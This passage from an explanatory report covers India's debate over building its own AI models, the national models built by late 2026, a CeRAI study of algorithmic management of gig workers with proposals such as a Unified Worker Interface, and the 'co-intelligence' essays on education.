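They argued that India has its own stereotypes and ideas of fairness, and that models must cope with regional dialects and accents. They also wanted research on how AI will affect employment in a country with a large informal workforce and uneven digital skills. Other Indian researchers have since tested models and data for bias. Shaastra's *AI for India* (2026) describes Indic-Bias, a benchmark in which the research group AI4Bharat asks a model questions relevant to different communities and religions and compares the quality of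 the answers. Before testing its data for gender bias, the data company Karya ran workshops to learn what such bias meant to the communities it worked with.

In an early 2025 column, Ravindran and Narayanan wrote that even the latest models "struggle with truly novel questions" because their training data limits them. That claim was out of date by November 2026, when AI had answered some of the hardest novel questions in mathematics. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) describes how about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to show that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. People had helped by narrowing the search, and a formal computer check of the proof took another 17 hours. About 100 agents also solved a related problem, on the Euler equations, in about 50 hours. The column had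 used the limit to argue for research into better model designs and more efficient training, which India still has a reason to fund, though the reason is now mostly cost.

### The case for using other people's models

Nandan Nilekani, who co-founded Infosys and led the creation of Aadhaar, had argued the opposite in December 2024. According to WebJosh's *With DeepSeek, are India's foundational AI model dreams closer to reality?*, he said that "foundation models are not the best use of your money" and that if India had $50 billion, it should spend it on computing infrastructure. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, replied that Nilekani was wrong to push Indians to ignore model-training skills. For some, DeepSeek's success strengthened Nilekani's case. Nadh (2025) called foundation models a commodity in *DeepSeek, AI sovereignty, and India*.

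India's record with home-grown technology also supports the sceptics. In *India's Foundational Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Model Ambitions*, Palit and Kaur (2026) cite the state chip maker founded in 1976, which fell short of its goals, and the Indian video apps that couldn't match TikTok even after the government protected them from it. India spends 0.6 per cent of its GDP on research, while China spends 2.4 per cent. Money for a large model would also come from the budget that pays for public services.

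Palit and Kaur nevertheless favour a middle course, because a foreign supplier can raise its prices or cut off access. Shaastra reported that the US government directed Anthropic in June 2026 to block foreign nationals from its advanced models. This weakens the case for relying on closed models, which run on the supplier's computers, more than the case for open ones, which Indians can keep using once they have downloaded them. Sashikumaar Ganesan, a professor at IISc, told Shaastra that the companies behind open models may eventually stop sharing new ones. India could then still use the older models but would fall steadily behind.

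Dayasindhu wanted to go further than the Shaastra column. In *We need to Replicate Aadhaar Experience in Foundational AI*, an article for The Times of India, he and Rishikesha T. Krishnan, the director of IIM Bangalore, praised the government's call for proposals for its focus on Indian problems. But they would also have liked a national team to build general-purpose models and measure them against the world's best. They thought a national mission could attract leading Indian researchers from abroad, as Aadhaar and UPI had drawn on the country's best talent. They asked who would be the Nilekani of AI, though Nilekani himself opposed spending the money this way.

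The Aadhaar comparison is weaker than it looks because Aadhaar and UPI became more useful as more people joined, and no foreign rival offered a better version every few months. An Indian general-purpose model would face that competition from the start. Krishnan and Dayasindhu partly recognised this, since they expected that the government would have to offer customers incentives at first. China's example also suggests a long wait. In *India Needs to Think About Its LeapFrog Moment in AI Research* (Jacob, 2025), Ravindran pointed out that the Chinese government had begun investing more than a decade before DeepSeek's success.

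### What India had built by late 2026

India mostly built the specialised and Indian-language models that Ravindran and Narayanan had recommended for the near term. The largest public effort is BharatGen, a government-funded consortium that IIT Bombay leads and IIT Madras belongs to. By March 2026 it had produced models for text, speech and scanned documents, and aimed to support more than 20 Indian languages, according to Palit and Kaur. It also made MahaGPT, an assistant that answers questions about the Maharashtra government's orders in Marathi and English. Fractal Analytics released Vaidya 2.0, a reasoning model for healthcare, in February 2026. Ganesan's start-up plans to release BrahmAI, a model for engineering problems, in early 2027.

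So two of the column's three critical fields, governance and healthcare, had Indian models in some form, but the third, national security, was the weak point. In June 2026, Ravindran told Singh that it was not yet clear whether India's own models could find and exploit software flaws by themselves, because their developers had not initially focused on this. Ravindran advised India to use existing foreign and open models to repair its software at once rather than wait for home-grown ones. In the longer run, he thought India should try to join the United States and China in building the most capable models.

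Only parts of the DPI for AI existed. The government offered cheaper computing power through a national portal, and its BHASHINI programme supplied language data and translation. In November 2026, Ravindran and colleagues were still proposing to join such pieces into a public system, in a CeRAI paper that Narayanan did not contribute to. They wrote that India "does not need a single sovereign supermodel" and should build shared services on which many smaller models can run. They also proposed first asking whether a task needs AI at all, a step missing from the 2025 column. In one of their examples, an advice service for farmers, a decision tree (a fixed series of questions that needs very little computing power) would identify the crop disease from soil data, and a small language model would explain the result in Tamil.

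## Research on gig workers and on learning with AI, 2025 and 2026

### A study of work run by apps

After writing with Ravindran mostly about the AI that India should build, Narayanan studied gig workers with Omir Kumar of CeRAI. Their report, *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (Kumar and Narayanan, 2026), examines how software controls the working day of drivers, couriers and home-service workers who get their jobs through apps. CeRAI released it in 2025, and Kumar and Narayanan reposted it in June 2026. It cites NITI Aayog estimates that India had about 7.7 million gig workers in 2020–21 and could have 23.5 million by 2029–30.

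Their subject is algorithmic management, the use of software to allocate, price, monitor and evaluate people's work. In delivery and transport, the software adjusts prices and plans routes. On freelance websites, it monitors workers, matches them with clients and carries out personnel decisions (United Nations Development Programme, 2025). Workers deal with a system instead of a person and learn little about how it decides.

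Kumar and Narayanan drew on interviews, most of them in person, with 16 workers around Delhi and in Bengaluru. The fieldwork included dark stores, the small warehouses from which companies deliver groceries within minutes. They also drew on video interviews with 21 other people, including executives of the grocery companies BigBasket and Zepto, two members of the All India Gig Workers Union and several academics.

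The report doesn't explain how the researchers found the 16 workers. A manager and a union organiser would probably have introduced them to quite different people. Several proposals depend on the government, and the description of the method mentions policymakers, but the list of 21 includes no serving government official. itihaasa's 2018 study of AI research had the same gap.

The report also discloses that one author used to work at an Indian gig platform. The Tribune's *CeRAI calls for human-centric AI in gig work* (December 2025) shows that this was Kumar, who had worked at the food delivery company Zomato. That experience probably helped Kumar ask good questions, and the report criticises platforms at length. Kumar's past job is still relevant to the report's recommendation that the industry lead the writing of its own code of conduct.

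Kumar and Narayanan judged what they heard by the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the people who are worst off. A platform knows far more than its couriers about where orders will come from. Under this principle, that advantage is acceptable if it leaves couriers better off than a more equal arrangement would, and unjust if the company uses it to pay them less. Applying the principle properly requires knowing how couriers would fare under the more equal arrangement, which 16 interviews can't establish.

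### A penalty of 3,200 rupees

One interviewee described a food delivery worker who lost 3,200 rupees (about 35 US dollars) after a single customer complaint. Kumar and Narayanan note that this could be a large part of a week's income. The story is second-hand, and they don't name the company or say whether the worker appealed.

The complaint goes into a performance record along with customer ratings, late deliveries and the share of orders the worker accepts. The record may not show why the food was late. Drivers said the apps didn't account for traffic, and one interviewee knew of a company that reportedly kept enforcing its targets while its warehouse was flooded. The evidence can also be wrong. One worker sent a selfie in the company T-shirt and still received a penalty for not wearing it. Another said the same selfie check sometimes failed to detect a friend using his account.

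The worker then opens the app's chat support, the feature that workers used most. It works well for urgent problems, such as a customer who doesn't answer the phone. For penalties, missing pay and blocked accounts, workers described replies that came with no deadline, solved nothing or gave no reason. One said that a chatbot "only responds based on the data fed into it". Before the Covid-19 pandemic, workers could take such a dispute to local staff, but companies then cut those jobs sharply. In some cases, software can shut workers out of their accounts after a set number of infractions, with no clear way to appeal.

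Kumar and Narayanan call this "structural violence", the peace researcher Johan Galtung's term for harm that comes from how institutions work and not from one person's act. The term is strong for a bad complaints system, but it fits in one respect, since the worker can't find anyone responsible.

### Who workers think is in charge

Most of the workers either did not know what AI was or thought their company didn't use it. One suggested the company use AI to assign orders along his route, apparently unaware that software already assigned them. When the researchers asked who decided on orders, pay and incentives, workers named a supervisor, a store manager or "a team in Bangalore".

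Kumar and Narayanan treat this as a sign of how little power the workers have, since people can't contest a process they don't understand. The workers were partly right, though. Software applies the rules, but people at the company write them and can change them. During the fieldwork in Delhi, couriers switched off their accounts in protest because their pay had fallen while new recruits earned more for the same work. The company raised payouts, and the strike ended.

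The most serious accusation came from workers who believed that apps slowed their orders just as they came close to earning a bonus. One interviewee gave this as an example of "algorithmic cruelty". The accusation is harder to judge because orders also slow when demand falls at the end of a busy period, and workers can't tell the two causes apart. Only the company's own records could show the cause, which is a good reason for the independent audits that the report recommends.

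The benefits in the report are more concrete. An electrician joined a platform after failing to find customers by handing out visiting cards. He paid off his debts and could support his family. New workers can register online and start earning within hours instead of days, and they don't lose wages by attending interviews. Some apps show earnings as they build up, offer accident insurance or have an emergency button. One logs drivers off after a set number of hours so that they don't drive exhausted.

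Most workers did not expect machines to replace them, because machines can't climb stairs or cope with potholes. Most of the AI researchers whom itihaasa interviewed in 2018 had also expected no large loss of jobs. A dark-store executive preferred people because a machine can't be pushed to work faster.

### What larger surveys found

Sixteen people can describe how a penalty works, but they are too few to show how common it is, so the report relies on other surveys for that. In a 2024 survey by the Indian group PAIGAM and the University of Pennsylvania, 68 per cent of cab drivers reported unexplained deductions. Janpahal, a non-profit whose founding secretary was one of the 21 interviewees, surveyed 5,000 platform workers the same year. Only 2.3 per cent of them were women, and 85 per cent of those surveyed said they worked more than eight hours a day.

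These figures support the complaints about pay, although both surveys came from groups that campaign for workers or study their grievances. A 2023 study by the National Council of Applied Economic Research supports the more favourable view. About 32 per cent of the food delivery workers in that study had been out of work for 5.4 months before they joined.

Evidence from other countries suggests that the software is only part of the cause. Policy Circle's *Invisible bosses* reports that the International Labour Organization (ILO) found algorithmic management was eroding job quality across India, while a study by the ILO and the European Commission found few harmful effects in France and Italy. Stronger labour laws may explain some of the difference.

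Narayanan said on the AI4India podcast, as The Tribune reported, that gig work "remains under-researched", especially from the viewpoint of social justice. That is too strong, because the National Law School in Bengaluru and the non-profit IT for Change had published on the subject in 2023 and early 2025. *There's no ghost in the machine!*, by Sanjay, Chami and colleagues, is their field study of how workers experience gig work. Tamil Nadu, where IIT Madras is located, has since published its own report, *Study on the Status of Platform-Based Gig Workers in Tamil Nadu* (Sankara Pandi and Shanmugavelan, 2026). Kumar and Narayanan's main addition is their account of what workers believe about the technology.

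### Explanations, appeals and dark patterns

Kumar and Narayanan seek a middle path between leaving platforms alone and regulating them heavily. Their firmest proposal is a legal right to an explanation and a human review whenever software closes an account or significantly cuts a worker's earnings. The courier who lost 3,200 rupees would learn, in a familiar language, which rule applied and what the evidence was, and could appeal to a person with authority to cancel the penalty.

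The report includes a mock-up of a better suspension notice, with the evidence, an appeal button and a deadline, but the details need work. The suspension lasts 72 hours and an appeal takes 24 to 72 hours, so a worker could serve the whole suspension before winning the appeal. The notice describes earnings as "unaffected", although a suspended courier can't earn anything, and it offers no compensation for a mistaken suspension. Pausing all but the most urgent suspensions during an appeal would solve most of these problems.

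The report also proposes a public list of harmful patterns in gig apps. It distinguishes "dark patterns", screens that mislead or pressure the user, from problems in a platform's rules and business model. Six of its nine examples are below.

| Pattern | What the worker meets | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| False urgency | A job offer with a countdown of 5 to 10 seconds | At least 30 to 60 seconds to decide, with one extension |
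| Wage concealment | Full pay appears only after the worker accepts or finishes | Pay formula, distance and expected time on the offer |
| Moving targets | Bonus thresholds change without warning | Fixed terms and 7 to 14 days' notice of changes |
| Biased ratings | Low marks for traffic or a slow restaurant | Automatic adjustment for outside delays |
| Excessive monitoring | Hidden settings for background location | A separate choice for each permission and a log of recent data |
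| Unfair deactivation | A one-line notice without evidence | The rule, the evidence and an appeal button on one screen |

These repairs are specific enough for a company to build and an inspector to check, but several would cost platforms money or slow them down. A courier who takes a minute to consider an offer uses a tenth of the time in a ten-minute delivery. Kumar and Narayanan propose that platforms check themselves against the list and report voluntarily, but the companies with the worst practices have the least reason to do that. One interviewee thought competition would keep platforms honest because workers can leave for a better offer, but workers can't compare offers when an app hides the pay until they have accepted.

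In 2026 the two wrote about the subject in *Easing gig workers' stress*, an article for the newspaper The Hindu BusinessLine that CeRAI lists among Narayanan's publications.

### The Unified Worker Interface

Kumar and Narayanan's largest proposal is the Unified Worker Interface (UWI), a digital public infrastructure for work modeled on UPI, which lets customers of different banks and apps pay one another. UWI would be a set of common rules that any platform could use, and a neutral body would run it.

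Each worker would have a permanent identity, such as name@uwi, verified by a national ID. An employer would post a job in a standard format with the task, skills, place and pay. When the worker finished, the system would add the job, the payment and the customer's feedback to a record that the worker could take to any other platform. A courier with five good years on one app would no longer start from nothing on the next, and could use the record as proof of income for a bank loan.

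The same record would support social security. The system could automatically set aside a contribution for health insurance or a pension with each payment, even if the worker used three apps in a day. This is the best argument for UWI, because a government can't easily collect contributions for people who work for several companies that don't share records.

Portable ratings are riskier. If the complaint behind the 3,200-rupee penalty was false, it harms the courier on one app today, and under UWI it could do so on all of them. The neutral body would settle disputes, but these could involve millions of ratings, and the report doesn't estimate the cost of handling them or of UWI as a whole. It would be sensible to establish the right to appeal first, then start UWI with identity, earnings and benefits, and add ratings only once appeals work.

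Privacy is a related problem. Kumar and Narayanan object to platforms that check which rival apps a worker uses, yet UWI would put work from every app into one record. They say workers would control who sees it, but that control is weak if a lender or platform can refuse anyone who won't share the full history.

They also suggest that UWI would make it practically irrelevant whether a worker is an employee or a "partner", the label platforms prefer. That may be true for insurance and loans, but employment status can also determine rights to a minimum wage, paid leave and protection from dismissal, which a better record of someone's work doesn't create.

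### The law since the report

Kumar and Narayanan thought the government should first bring into force the Code on Social Security, which Parliament passed in 2020. The Code recognises gig workers and provides for accident, health, maternity and old-age schemes. The government brought it into force on 21 November 2025, so the June 2026 copy of their report is out of date in describing the Code's gig-work provisions as not yet in effect.

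Workers will benefit only once the schemes are running and platforms are paying into them. Open's *The Centre is formalising measures*, written before the Code took effect, described a plan for platforms to contribute 1 to 2 per cent of their revenue to a social security fund. UWI could help collect that money, but India already has e-Shram, a national database where the labour ministry has been registering gig workers. Extending e-Shram might be a cheaper way to begin.

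Some states have gone further in regulating algorithms. Karnataka's law requires platforms to explain in plain language how workers can get information about the automated systems that affect them. Rajasthan, Bihar, Jharkhand and Telangana have also passed or drafted gig-work laws.

### From data gigs to co-intelligence

The report's one proposal for new income is for platforms to offer "data gigs", in which a driver waiting for a passenger might record a sentence in a local language or label a photograph. Workers could progress to detailed labelling, then to checking AI systems for safety and bias. Uber has already tested a version with drivers in India.

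This work could supply the Indian-language data that Ravindran and Narayanan wanted for their proposed DPI for AI, but it looks less secure as a career than driving. UNDP points out that generative AI can't deliver food, while many online gigs are easy to automate, and simple labelling is likely to be among the first to be automated.

The idea of data gigs draws on another of Narayanan's collaborations, with Venkat Ramaswamy. In *The Co-Intelligence Revolution* (2025), they argue that a new industrial revolution will come from people and AI creating value together, not from machines replacing people. Ramaswamy is a professor at the University of Michigan's business school who introduced the idea of "co-creation", in which companies and their customers produce value jointly, in 2004, according to Talks at Google (2025), where the two presented the book. Co-intelligence (COIN) extends the idea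 to AI systems.

The book gives more than a hundred examples, which can show that people and AI sometimes work well together, but not that this will be more common than AI replacing people. Both can happen in the same office. A fair test would also count the failures. Purkayastha (2026), in *Unlocking New Frontiers of Value*, cites an MIT study in which 95 per cent of AI projects were not making money.

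Purkayastha called the book "by and large a wasted opportunity", and complained that Ramaswamy and Narayanan repeat the industry's marketing and never explain what they mean by intelligence. The complaint about definitions is fair, and they have not answered it in their later work. The mathematical results of 2026 have greatly weakened the review's other main argument, that language models only mimic text.

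IIT Madras's school of data science and AI has set up a network around the idea with itihaasa. The network, CeRAI's *Co‑Intelligence Network (CoIN)*, lists fellows including Ramaswamy, Ravindran, Narayanan and the former world chess champion Viswanathan Anand, and five areas of interest: the planet, development, work, AI, and learning and governance. The gig-worker study belongs to the work strand and is the most substantial evidence the network has produced so far. It mostly describes software controlling people, with little sign of the partnership in the book.

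### The COIN essays on education

Ramaswamy and Narayanan also publish a newsletter, The Co-Intelligence Revolution, which reached its 185th essay about a year after its launch. The essays, published roughly every two days, are quick statements of ideas rather than research studies. CeRAI lists seven essays from 2026 that the two wrote together, all on learning. They include *Imagining a COIN University*, *Why Curriculum Is No Longer the Unit of Design* and *The New Unit of Educational Design: Interaction Loops and TDIs*.

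TDI stands for "Tokenized Dynamic Intelligence", one of several terms that make the theory hard to follow. Ramaswamy (2026), in *COIN #185. Toward Co-DPIs for Co-Innovating Social Change*, uses it for what people and AI systems learn from an interaction and pass on to others. Suppose a teacher finds that pupils understand fractions better with coins than with diagrams. An AI system could combine that report with similar ones and translate it for teachers elsewhere. They would decide whether to try it, and their results would go back into the system. Ramaswamy wants public digital systems to support these learning loops, and credits the theory to *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, a book by Ramaswamy, Ozcan and Narayanan (2026).

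In education, then, Ramaswamy and Narayanan would start from the exchange between student, teacher and AI rather than from a fixed list of topics. This makes sense for deciding how to teach, since a student who gets a quick response to a mistake can correct it before moving on. It is less useful for deciding what to teach, because someone still has to decide that fractions come before algebra and what a doctor must know before treating patients, and such decisions make up much of a curriculum.

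Researchers could test the theory by giving some classes AI-supported loops and others ordinary lessons, then comparing what the students remember months later. Ramaswamy makes testing harder by writing in his essay that a co-intelligent public infrastructure is not a platform, an app or "even a system in the traditional sense". UWI is much easier to assess because Kumar and Narayanan specify what it would record and do.

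### Current projects

Some of Narayanan's projects at CeRAI study practical questions that the essays don't cover. CeRAI's *GenAI4Edu* describes an initiative to study whether generative AI helps teachers and students, how reliable it is, and whether it threatens the role of human teachers. Narayanan and Karthik Raman are its listed researchers, and itihaasa is a partner.

CeRAI lists two more education projects, both with Ravindran, Kumar and Sriya Sridhar. One covers AI in higher education and the future of knowledge. The other is a collaboration with the Aapti Institute, a Bengaluru research group that also supplied two of the gig study's interviewees. UPRIGHT, a "seeding project" on how risky uses of generative AI arise, compares richer and poorer parts of the world. None of the publications CeRAI lists for Narayanan reports results from any of the four projects.
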